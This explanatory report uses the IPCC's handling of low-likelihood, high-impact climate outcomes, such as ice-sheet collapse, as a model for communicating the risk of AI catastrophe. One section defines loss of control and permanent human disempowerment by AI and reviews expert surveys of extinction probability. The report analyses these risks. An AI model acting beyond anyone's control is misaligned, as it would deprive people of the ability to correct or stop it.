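# Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes in IPCC climate assessment as a model for communicating the risk of AI catastrophe

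## How IPCC reports state uncertainty, and what is meant by AI catastrophe

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the international body that assesses climate science for governments. Its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) defines a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome as one whose probability is low or not well known and whose effects on society and ecosystems could be very large. The collapse of an ice sheet is a typical example. AR6 could not dismiss such outcomes, but it had no reliable probability for several of them. It kept them outside its assessed ranges for the future climate and described them separately, in some cases as storylines, which are accounts of how events could unfold that give no probability for the whole sequence.

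People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar difficulty. Some experts think that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, others find this implausible, and there is no generally accepted probability. The IPCC's practice is one possible model for writing about such outcomes.

### The IPCC and its Sixth Assessment Report

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. The IPCC calls its assessments "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive," meaning that they report what research has found and what would happen under different futures, but leave the choice of policy to governments.

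Those authors are volunteer scientists. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's Bureau (its co-chairs and vice-chairs) nominate them, and the Bureau selects them, aiming for a balance of expertise, gender, region and previous experience. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The IPCC later publishes all the comments with the authors' replies.

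Working Group I, one of three, assesses the physical science of how the climate has changed, how far people caused the change, and what would follow from different levels of emissions. Its AR6 volume, *Climate Change 2021* (IPCC, 2021), came out in August 2021. According to the preface, 198 lead authors assessed more than 14,000 publications, and 1,891 individual reviewers and 47 governments sent in 78,007 comments. The preface lists storylines and low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes among the key new topics. AR6 is still the latest complete assessment, since the IPCC (2026) opened the first draft of the next Working Group I report to expert review only in August 2026.

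According to an IPCC (2024) factsheet, governments "accept" the long underlying chapters of a report as a whole, but "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line in a session with the scientists who drafted it. The scientists must ensure that any change of wording stays consistent with the chapters. Working Group I's session for AR6 ran online from 26 July to 6 August 2021. Member governments therefore agreed to the short sentences on ice sheets and ocean currents that readers quote from AR6.

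The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is comparable to an IPCC report, but governments had less influence over it. Its advisory panel, with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, gave only technical feedback, and the writers kept full discretion over the content.

### Likelihood and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out two scales for describing uncertainty, which AR6 kept. Likelihood is a probability expressed in words, and confidence is a judgement of how well the research supports a finding.

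To assign a level of confidence to a finding, a team of authors rates the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It also rates the agreement among sources and experts as "low", "medium" or "high". The team then combines the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. There is no formula for combining them, so two teams could assign different levels even if both found medium evidence and high agreement, though more evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence. Each team has to explain its reasoning in the chapter, in what the guidance calls a traceable account.

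For example, the Working Group I *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) states that carbon dioxide concentrations in 2019 were "higher than at any time in at least 2 million years (high confidence)". High confidence means that the evidence is good and specialists largely agree, not that the statement has, say, an 80% chance of being true. Mastrandrea and colleagues explicitly warned against reading confidence as a probability.

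Likelihood works differently, because each phrase stands for a fixed range:

| Phrase | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

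Allan and colleagues wrote, for instance, that human influence is "very likely the main driver" of the retreat of glaciers around the world since the 1990s. They used "main driver" to mean responsible for more than half of the change. The statement therefore means there is at least a 90% probability that people caused more than half of the retreat. Such a probability can be based on statistics, climate models or a formal survey of expert judgement.

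The ranges overlap, so an outcome that is very likely is also likely. For grave outcomes, it matters more that using any phrase in the table means claiming to know something about the probability. Even calling an event exceptionally unlikely means claiming that its chance is at most 1%. No phrase on the scale means that the probability is unknown. Mastrandrea and colleagues specifically warned authors against writing "about as likely as not" when they simply lack knowledge.

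The guidance sets out a series of steps for reporting findings, based on how much scientists know. Where they understand a process poorly or cannot measure it, they give no confidence level, only the terms for evidence and agreement. For example, Allan and colleagues found "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that people had influenced the loss of ice in Antarctica. If scientists know the direction of a change, or its rough order of magnitude, they can usually add a confidence level. If they can defend a range of values, they should attach a likelihood to it when they have grounds for one. If they have a probability for an event, or a full probability distribution, they normally report a likelihood.

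A finding can therefore carry confidence without a likelihood, when authors can judge how strong the case for it is but cannot defensibly turn that judgement into a number. One of the best-known examples concerns the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries heat northward in the Atlantic. Allan and colleagues called it very likely that the AMOC will weaken this century, and reported "medium confidence that there will not be an abrupt collapse before 2100". A reader cannot tell from this whether the chance of collapse is 1% or 20%. Although they gave no likelihood for the collapse itself, they said it would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather and the water cycle, including weaker monsoons in Africa and Asia and drying in Europe. The guidance recommends that authors consider judging causes and effects separately in this way, especially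 where an uncertain cause would have grave and well-understood effects.

The two scales also appear together. Authors who state a likelihood should also state their confidence in it, though they may leave this out if their confidence is high. For example, Allan and colleagues give 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence) as the very likely range of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

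These scales are hard to apply consistently. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC special reports that followed the Fifth Assessment Report, notes complaints that the teams behind that assessment had used the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales remained unclear. Anyone who borrows them for another field should expect the same problems.

### Emissions scenarios

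A projection in AR6 describes what the climate would do if emissions followed a given path. Allan and colleagues used five such paths, called emissions scenarios, from very low to very high. In a scenario label such as SSP2-4.5, the first part names a storyline of social and economic development and the second gives the extra energy trapped by the end of the century, in watts per square metre.

The likelihoods apply inside each scenario. Compared with 1850–1900, average warming in 2081–2100 is very likely to be 1.0–1.8°C under the very low scenario, 2.1–3.5°C under the intermediate one and 3.3–5.7°C under the very high one. Allan and colleagues did not assess how likely the scenarios themselves are, and they noted that the five do not cover every possible future. Without those weights, nobody can work out from AR6 an overall probability of, for example, 4°C of warming. The calculation would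 be

P(4°C or more) = sum over all scenarios of P(4°C or more, given the scenario) × P(scenario),

and AR6 supplies material only for the first factor. The second depends largely on what people and governments decide to do.

Very high warming can result from very high emissions, or from the climate responding to emissions more strongly than scientists expect. A very likely range covers at least 90% of the probability, which leaves up to 10% for values below and above it combined. The low-likelihood warming that AR6 discusses lies above the range for a given scenario, and it can occur under low emissions as well as high ones.

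Allan and colleagues left clusters of large volcanic eruptions out of the scenarios because nobody can predict them, but mentioned them as another possible source of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes. They thought it likely that at least one large eruption would occur this century. Several within a few decades, which has happened before, would disturb the climate for much longer than a single eruption would.

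### The headline on low-likelihood outcomes

The 2010 guidance had already encouraged authors to report on the tails of their distributions, the improbable values at either end. Risk depends on both probability and consequences, so an improbable outcome can still account for much of the risk if its consequences are large or irreversible. Authors were to give numbers where possible and a qualitative assessment otherwise.

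Allan and colleagues put the result under a headline of its own. Low-likelihood outcomes, they wrote, "cannot be ruled out and are part of risk assessment", the first half of which asserts a possibility and gives no number. The headline names four kinds:

- ice-sheet collapse;
- abrupt changes in ocean circulation, such as a collapse of the AMOC;
- some compound extreme events, in which several hazards coincide, for example a heatwave with a drought, or extremes in several regions at once;
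- warming substantially larger than the very likely range.

If warming exceeded its range, rainfall and many other features of the climate would leave their ranges too. But the first three kinds of outcome could also occur while warming stayed within its range. Allan and colleagues had high confidence that the probability of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes rises as the world warms. This finding is useful to a government deciding on emissions, even though they put no general figure on that probability.

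The headline appears in the summary's section on risk assessment and adaptation, separate from the main temperature projections. A planner who reads only the projections could miss it.

### AI catastrophe and loss of control

AI catastrophe means harm from AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Some laws use a much lower threshold. Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" includes the risk that one of the most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An assessor might have decent evidence about events of that size and almost none about extinction, so we can infer little about the probability of one from the probability of the other.

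*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between several kinds of existential catastrophe: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence and any means of regaining it. A disaster from which humanity recovers is not existential, but it would still count as an AI catastrophe in the sense above if it killed a large part of the population. Disempowerment need not begin with a disaster at all. These distinctions matter because people may otherwise move, without noticing, from an argument that AI could plausibly do serious harm to the much stronger conclusion that it could end humanity.

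In this report, loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and control cannot readily be regained. This follows Bengio and colleagues, who count a scenario as loss of control if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, instead defines it as a human operator no longer being able to prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. If the operator could do none of these things but someone else, such as the company that owns the computers, could still switch the system off, that would be loss of control under the Institute's definition but not under the one used here.

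Loss of control and AI catastrophe overlap only partly. Bengio and colleagues note that loss-of-control scenarios vary in severity, and that some experts consider outcomes as severe as human extinction credible. A system that escaped control, did limited damage and was eventually stopped at great expense would not be a catastrophe. Conversely, if a person used AI to help make a biological weapon and killed millions, that would be a catastrophe even if every AI system involved did what its user asked.

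Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, which is close to AR6's description of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes. Experts disagree about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them, so they have no agreed probability to report. AR6 had a similar problem with the ice sheets. It drew on physical theory, measurements and a record of past climates, but still gave no probability for some of the worst outcomes. Can an assessment of AI, which deals with outcomes at least as grave, use AR6's methods for communicating uncertainty?

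## Outcomes of low probability and outcomes of unknown probability

### The AR6 definition

In the AR6 glossary, the IPCC applies the term "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome" to outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known", which are two different states of knowledge. If trials have found that a drug causes liver failure in one patient in a thousand, doctors know that the risk is low. If nobody has tested the drug, the risk may be low, or it may be one in five.

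The definition's example of a poorly known probability is deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Yet its next sentence refers to everything in the category as "such low-likelihood outcomes". Governments approved this wording in a footnote to the Summary for Policymakers, and in August 2021 the IPCC changed Chapter 1 of the Working Group I report to match it.

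The IPCC uses very high climate sensitivity to illustrate outcomes of low probability in a Chapter 1 figure. It calls sensitivities outside the very likely range of 2–5°C low-likelihood outcomes. A sensitivity of 4.5°C is therefore not a low-likelihood outcome, although it lies outside the likely range of 2.5–4°C. Low values can also qualify, such as 1.8°C, which would mean less warming.

How probable is a sensitivity above 5°C? "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, so

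P(below 2°C) + P(above 5°C) ≤ 10%.

This allows any probability from 0 to 10% above 5°C. To get a single number, we have to treat the range as containing exactly 90% of the probability, as Allan and colleagues do when they call a very likely range a "90% interval". We also have to assume that the remaining 10% divides evenly between the two ends, which gives 5% above 5°C. The words "very likely" don't require an even split, since the statement would be just as true if 2% of the probability lay below the range and 8% above it. The IPCC does use the 5% and 95% values of projected warming elsewhere in the same figure, which fits an even split. But it has only medium confidence in the upper limit, so the 5% is a rough estimate, though one that rests on several kinds of evidence about the climate and that a planner can use.

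No such calculation is possible for the ice sheets. The IPCC could not rule out a sea level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, "due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes". It gave this statement low confidence and no likelihood, so the chance could be well under 1% or above 10%. Yet AR6 labels both this outcome and a climate sensitivity above 5°C "low-likelihood, high-impact".

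### New names for the category

Soon after AR6, 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *High-impact risks from climate tipping elements*, a review for climate negotiators and other decision-makers, objected to AR6's "low-likelihood" label for these risks because their probabilities were "not necessarily known to be low". It described them instead as risks of high impact and high uncertainty.

The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research, took up the problem with the IPCC at a workshop in Paris on 26–28 November 2025, the week before the first author meeting for the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report (AR7). Participants considered whether four terms from the AR6 glossary had caused confusion or disagreement. According to the workshop report, WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), they agreed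 that "low likelihood" wrongly suggests that the IPCC has assessed the likelihood and found it to be low.

The participants instead proposed "High Impact Potential" events, meaning events whose probability is not well known but whose impacts would be severe on a large scale. They also debated "possible" and "plausible", and wanted a word that would not imply any probability. They put "high impact" first so that readers would apply "potential" to the event and not to its impacts, though a reader could easily still apply it to the impacts. They recommended the abbreviation HIP and warned against HIPE, presumably because it sounds like "hype". The IPCC has not endorsed the proposal.

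In its *High Impact Climate Possibilities (HICP) glossary of terms, and guidance* (July 2026), the Met Office, the United Kingdom's national weather service, introduces the term "high-impact climate possibilities" and advises against any further use of the older terms. It explains that people had applied "low likelihood" to a very broad set of outcomes, many of which had likelihoods that were unknown or possibly higher than the label implied. It prefers "possibilities" to "events" because most of these outcomes are complex developments with no single date or place. The new category is narrower than AR6's because it leaves out compound weather extremes, which AR6 named in its headline but whose effects can be more local. It also leaves out unexpected human actions, to focus on how the climate responds.

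The workshop's definition no longer includes outcomes whose probability is known to be low. A strict reading might exclude a climate sensitivity above 5°C, because its probability is roughly known. The Met Office defines its possibilities as behaviours whose probability is "not easily quantified", but gives high climate sensitivity as an example. It deals with this difficulty by advising scientists to state what they know about the likelihood of a particular outcome, along with their confidence, or to say that they don't know. It prefers to name each outcome individually, since no umbrella term can convey all of this information.

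AR7 may still use the old term. According to the workshop report, the title of Chapter 8 in AR7's Working Group I volume includes the words "low-likelihood high impact events". The workshop asked AR7's authors to consider the new definitions.

There are reasons to keep the old term. Governments approved it, and keeping it would help people who compare AR7 with AR6 see that the two reports discuss the same outcomes. "Low-likelihood" is also true and useful for some outcomes. Putting a climate sensitivity above 5°C in a category of events with poorly known probabilities discards some of what scientists have learned. A term that mentions only the impact could also make an outcome sound expected. The Met Office apparently saw this danger, because its plain-language explanation adds that people should not expect these impacts in the near future.

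However, someone who reads "low-likelihood" about an ice sheet may wrongly conclude that the probability has been found to be low, and will have no reason to check the glossary. "High-impact possibility" gives no information about probability, so the reader has to look further. If one name has to cover outcomes of both low and unknown probability, the newer names are safer. It would be better to use "low-likelihood" only where an assessment has found a low probability, and to describe the other outcomes as having a probability that is not well known.

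### Survey estimates of AI catastrophe

Researchers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so most of the available probability estimates come from asking people.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of AI since 2016. It published its latest results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, using responses from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

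The survey's respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also combined answers from 1,489 people across three versions of the question. Of these people, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

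The median for the general question had been 5% in 2023, but opinion may have shifted less than the medians suggest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in that round gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. A median reaches 10% once half the answers are 10% or higher, so when the share is already near half, a few changed answers can double the median. The spread of answers, which ran from 0% to 100% in the 2023 round, is more informative.

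These figures warrant caution. Nine in ten invitees did not reply, and AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled. Answers can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In the same survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the answer was 2098, a gap of 56 years that it cannot fully explain. Since such similar questions produced such different answers, a figure for extinction could also shift a great deal with different wording.

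The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers from May and June 2026. The Institute asked for the probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasters answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers, with the narrowest phrase on the IPCC's likelihood scale that fits each number.

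| Pace of AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% (exceptionally unlikely) | 1% (exceptionally unlikely) | 2% (extremely unlikely) |
| Rapid | 1% (exceptionally unlikely) | 5% (extremely unlikely) | 10% (very unlikely) |

Rapid progress multiplies the probability by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules first.

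To combine the two rows into an overall probability, we would need a probability for each pace of progress, just as an overall probability of 4°C of warming would require probabilities for the emissions scenarios. The average expert on the panel predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched the rapid scenario. This is a forecast of the panel's later opinions, not a 23% probability of rapid progress. According to a commenter in a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute initially reported the result as an unqualified probability and later corrected its report.

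The two surveys also cover different outcomes. Only the AI Impacts question covers people permanently losing control of their future without mass deaths, and only the Institute's covers an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 15% of humanity, after which the survivors recover. Both are AI catastrophes as this report uses the term, so for a given period, a person's probability for any AI catastrophe must be at least as high as the larger of their answers to the two questions.

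Estimates for smaller disasters are much higher. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%. On the IPCC scale, 62% fits both "about as likely as not" and "more likely than not", while 70% counts as "likely".

Individual researchers have published estimates well above the survey medians. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without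 a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These three estimates rest on different assumptions, and people who announce such numbers are not a random sample, but the estimates show that some people who work closely with these systems would reject "unlikely" altogether.

### Choosing a label for AI catastrophe

In the IPCC's example of climate sensitivity, low-likelihood outcomes together have a probability of at most 10%. All of the panel's medians for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity meet that standard. The AI Impacts median of 10% is at the limit, and half the respondents gave that figure or a higher one. Calling AI catastrophe a low-likelihood outcome would therefore mean taking a side in a disagreement within the field. Readers would also wrongly assume that the label was based on a calculated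 probability, which was a concern at the Paris workshop.

Most of the medians are at or below 5%, and 10% could be called low in the ordinary sense, but a median from a divided group is not a shared judgement. In the IPCC's terms, agreement among these experts is low and the evidence behind their answers is limited. The IPCC allows a likelihood based on a formal survey of experts, but its authors must be able to defend the number, and here the number changes by a factor of five or more with the assumed pace of progress. Calling the risk "low" can also suggest that it is acceptable. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security experts surveyed saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above their tolerance for continuing to pursue global AI leadership.

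Saying that the probability is not well known assumes much less than saying that it is low, but it is not completely neutral. Researchers who consider AI catastrophe practically impossible will object to it, as will those who are confident that it is coming, because it implies that the evidence does not justify their confidence. The range of experts' answers supports that claim, and individual experts are also unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, across all its questions, to disagreement between experts and about half to uncertainty within each expert's own answers.

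"Unknown probability" overstates the uncertainty if readers take it to mean that there is nothing to report. Many AI researchers do not consider the risk negligible. Forecasters expect it to be several times higher if AI progresses rapidly, and they consider a disaster that kills dozens of people far more probable than one that kills hundreds of millions. These comparisons may be more reliable than the percentages themselves, because a forecaster whose estimates are all too high or all too low could still rank them correctly. Future surveys could collect more of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries to divide their probability among several levels of harm within five years, so that each expert's estimates for moderate and extreme outcomes could be compared.

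The Met Office's rule for climate possibilities would also work for AI catastrophe. An assessment can describe the probability as not well known, then report the survey results as evidence of what experts believe, with the question, the sample and the spread of answers. It should not turn the median into one of the IPCC's likelihood phrases. "Very unlikely" would fit the AI Impacts median of 10%, but in an IPCC report it would mean that the authors themselves had judged the probability to be no more than 10%.

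## Ice-sheet collapse and the range it is kept out of

Sea level rise is AR6's most fully worked example of scientists describing a grave outcome that they left out of an assessed range. In *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* (2021), Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues projected that global average sea level will likely rise by 0.63–1.01 metres by 2100 under the very high emissions scenario, compared with 1995–2014. This range includes only processes that they could project with at least medium confidence. A rapid collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet did not meet that threshold, so they included it in a second, wider set of projections, to which they gave low confidence.

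### How AR6 built the likely range

No single model can calculate everything that changes sea level, so Fox-Kemper and colleagues estimated five contributions separately and combined them. Three are the ice lost to the sea from glaciers, Greenland and Antarctica. The fourth is the expansion of seawater as it warms, and the fifth is the net effect of people pumping up groundwater and holding water back behind dams. They used the same warming projections for every contribution that depends on temperature, which kept the sea level figures consistent with the rest of AR6. The table gives the results for 2100 under very high emissions.

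| Contribution | Median (metres) | Likely range (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of seawater | 0.30 | 0.24–0.36 |
| Glaciers | 0.18 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.13 | 0.09–0.18 |
| Antarctic ice sheet | 0.12 | 0.03–0.34 |
| Water stored on land | 0.03 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Total | 0.77 | 0.63–1.01 |

The upper ends of the five ranges add up to 1.13 metres. The upper end of the total is lower because the contributions are unlikely to all reach their upper ends together.

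Antarctica has the widest range. Two large comparisons of ice-sheet models, ISMIP6 and LARMIP-2, estimated its contribution to sea-level rise. After some adjustments to make them comparable, the estimates were 0.03–0.14 metres from ISMIP6 and 0.05–0.34 metres from LARMIP-2. Much of the difference came from how quickly floating ice was assumed to melt from below as the ocean warms. LARMIP-2 used a sensitivity typical of the Amundsen Sea in West Antarctica, where warm water already reaches the glaciers, while most ISMIP6 runs used a value that matched melting averaged over the whole continent.

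Fox-Kemper and colleagues did not choose between the two. They combined them in a "p-box", or probability box, which takes the outermost values of several distributions. The 17th percentile of a distribution is the value with 17% of the probability below it, and the 83rd percentile has 17% above it. For Antarctica,

lower end = smaller of the two 17th percentiles = 0.03 m

upper end = larger of the two 83rd percentiles = 0.34 m.

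If either distribution is correct, at most 17% of the probability lies below the range and at most 17% above it. At least 66% therefore lies within the range, which meets the IPCC's threshold for "likely". The range allows for disagreement between the models, but not for anything they both leave out.

Fox-Kemper and colleagues had good reason to trust the processes they included, because they checked whether the known contributions explain past sea-level rise. For 1971–2018, the contributions add up to 72–117 millimetres and measurements of sea level give 73–146 millimetres, so the two agree within their uncertainties. But no ice sheet collapsed during those years, so the check provides no evidence about how fast one could collapse.

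For the same reason, Fox-Kemper and colleagues gave no "very likely" range for sea level, although AR6 gives such ranges for temperature. A "very likely" range should hold at least 90% of the probability, so it would have to include some of the outcomes they could not quantify.

### Two ways for an ice sheet to collapse

Much of the ice in West Antarctica rests on ground below sea level. Near the coast the ice becomes thin enough to float, and the place where it lifts off the ground is called the grounding line. The floating ice beyond this line, called an ice shelf, rubs against the sides of its bay and high points on the seabed, and this friction slows the ice behind it.

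Marine ice sheet instability can begin where the ground beneath the ice slopes downward inland. If warm water thins the ice shelf and the grounding line retreats, the line moves onto deeper ground, where the ice is thicker. Thicker ice flows faster into the sea, so the glacier loses more ice and the grounding line retreats again. This can continue without further warming until the line reaches ground that slopes upward or an ice shelf provides enough support to stop it. Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica rests on a bed that deepens inland. According to *Hard rocks and deep wetlands beneath Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica*, its drainage basin has accounted for about 5% of global sea level rise since 2002.

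Marine ice cliff instability is a more recent hypothesis about a more violent process. If an ice shelf breaks up quickly, for example because meltwater forces its cracks open, it can leave a bare cliff at the edge of the ice sheet. A cliff that stands more than about 100 metres above the water may collapse under its own weight. If the bed deepens inland, the next cliff is taller and collapses too. The retreat could be much faster than in marine ice sheet instability, because the ice breaks off instead of having to flow to the sea.

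Fox-Kemper and colleagues had different reasons for keeping the two out of the likely range. They had medium confidence in simulations of marine ice sheet instability, but low confidence in projections of its triggers, which are melting under the ice shelves and the break-up of the shelves. In simulations that removed all of Antarctica's ice shelves and did not let them grow back, the continent lost enough ice over 500 years to raise sea level by 2–10 metres, most of it in the first one or two centuries. Nobody expects all the shelves to disappear this century, but Fox-Kemper and colleagues had low confidence in that expectation as well.

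The IPCC had low confidence in both the trigger and the process of ice-cliff collapse. Only one ice-sheet model included cliff collapse, and researchers could test it only indirectly, against stationary cliffs and laboratory experiments. Crane Glacier on the Antarctic Peninsula retreated in a way consistent with the hypothesis after its ice shelf broke up, but steep cliffs in Greenland often became short floating tongues of ice without collapsing. The model could reproduce the high sea levels of past warm periods without cliff collapse, though evidence from the period about 125,000 years ago slightly favoured including it.

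Inclusion therefore depended on how well scientists could quantify a process, so even a process that will probably happen could be left out. In Box 9.4, on high-end sea level rise, Fox-Kemper and colleagues wrote that the main uncertainty is "'when' rather than 'if'". They had high confidence that sea level will eventually pass 1.01 metres in any scenario with further warming. This could take centuries or millennia, and the low-likelihood outcome is that it happens by 2100.

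### Where the low-confidence numbers came from

Fox-Kemper and colleagues used two further sources to show what the excluded processes might add. One was the 2021 version of the ice-cliff model. Its developers had improved the climate simulations since the 2016 version, so the ice shelves broke up later and the projected sea-level rise by 2100 was smaller.

The other was structured expert judgement, a formal way of asking specialists for numbers and combining their answers. Researchers typically test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. In the 2019 study that AR6 used, experts estimated how the ice sheets would respond if the world stabilised at 2°C or 5°C of warming. The method's advantage is that experts can allow for any process they think relevant, including ones that no model contains. Fox-Kemper and colleagues gave it low confidence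 because some experts may have counted processes that nobody can yet quantify well, and because nobody had examined their reasoning in detail.

They then made another p-box from three distributions for total sea level rise. The table shows the range between the 17th and 83rd percentiles under very high emissions.

| Basis of the projection | Rise by 2100 (metres) | Rise by 2150 (metres) |
|---|---|---|
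| Medium-confidence processes only | 0.63–1.01 | 0.98–1.88 |
| With the ice-cliff model | 0.82–1.19 | 2.57–4.82 |
| With structured expert judgement | 0.70–1.60 | 1.22–2.94 |
| Low-confidence range (all three combined) | 0.63–1.60 | 0.98–4.82 |

The wider range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, is 0.5 to 2.3 metres in 2100 and 0.9 to 5.4 metres in 2150. AR6 could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and Allan and colleagues gave 5 metres for 2150. Both figures fall between the 83rd and 95th percentiles.

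In the table, the upper end for 2100 comes entirely from the experts, and the ice-cliff model adds only 0.18 metres to the upper end of the likely range. The experts were worried about Greenland as well as Antarctica. Their 83rd percentile for Greenland alone was 0.59 metres, against 0.18 metres at the top of the likely range. By 2150 the ice-cliff model supplies the upper end, and without the model it would be 2.94 metres. The two sources' ranges for Antarctica's contribution in that year no longer overlap: 0.0–1.1 metres from the experts and 1.4–3.7 metres from the model. AR6's 5 metres therefore depends largely on one model of a process that nobody had observed from start to finish.

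The figure of 1.6 metres is the 83rd percentile of a particular set of calculations, which does not mean that sea level has a 17% chance of rising further. If one of the three distributions is right, the chance is at most 17%. But Fox-Kemper and colleagues had low confidence in the two distributions that reach beyond the likely range, and they did not estimate the chance that either is right. In the figures of the AR6 Synthesis Report, the IPCC drew the 83rd percentile as separate dashed lines and explained that it is "not part of a likely range".

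The likely range is also conditional, though less obviously, since it covers only medium-confidence processes. Fox-Kemper and colleagues explained in the main text that there may be as much as a 34% probability of a result outside the range from those processes alone, and that other processes could add to this. Box 9.4 simplifies this to a likelihood of up to 16% that the rise by 2100 will be higher than the range. That figure splits the remaining probability about evenly between the two ends and leaves out the other processes. Since those processes mostly add to sea level, the true chance of exceeding 1.01 metres could be above 16%, by an unknown amount.

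A scientist who worked on a separate survey of sea level experts pointed out on the climate blog RealClimate (2021) that this uncertainty only goes upward. The totals support this, since their lower end is 0.63 metres with or without the low-confidence processes. But ice-sheet models also leave out some processes that would slow the loss of ice, such as meltwater draining off an ice shelf before it can break the shelf apart.

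### A magnitude without a probability

Fox-Kemper and colleagues wrote that they could not robustly quantify the likelihood of high-end sea level rise before 2100, but they could still say roughly how large it might be, by when and under what conditions. Under low emissions, the processes they had left out made little difference to the projections for 2100. With the ice-cliff model the range was 0.35–0.48 metres, inside the likely range of 0.32–0.62 metres, though the experts' range reached 0.79 metres. This tells a government that cutting emissions reduces its exposure to the worst outcomes, even if it doesn't know how likely they are.

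Box 9.4 also includes a storyline in which the separate processes combine. Most of them depend on global and especially polar warming, so they would tend to strengthen together. Sea level could rise far above the likely range if one or two processes in Antarctica reached the top of their plausible ranges, or if several in both hemispheres were only moderately strong. The box identifies Thwaites Glacier as a place to watch, since at its recent rate of retreat it would reach deeper bedrock in about 30 years.

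The IPCC could give a magnitude for sea-level rise from ice-sheet collapse because every method produced an estimate in metres, even where confidence in it was low. The amount of ice and the area of the ocean are known, and the uncertainty is mostly about how fast the ice would be lost.

Van de Wal, Nicholls and colleagues (2022), in *A high-end estimate of sea-level rise for practitioners*, tried a different method to get a more defensible magnitude. They objected to structured expert judgement because a reader cannot tell which processes the experts had in mind. They included a process only if scientists understood its physics well enough, could link it to an amount of sea level rise, and could explain why that amount belonged in the upper tail. For glaciers, where the models are good, they took the average projection plus two standard deviations, which gave 0.27 metres by 2100 under very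 high emissions. For Greenland, they doubled the model result to about 0.30 metres because the models do not reproduce recent changes in atmospheric circulation that bring warm air over the ice. The Greenland figure is around half of what the experts' 83rd percentile implied.

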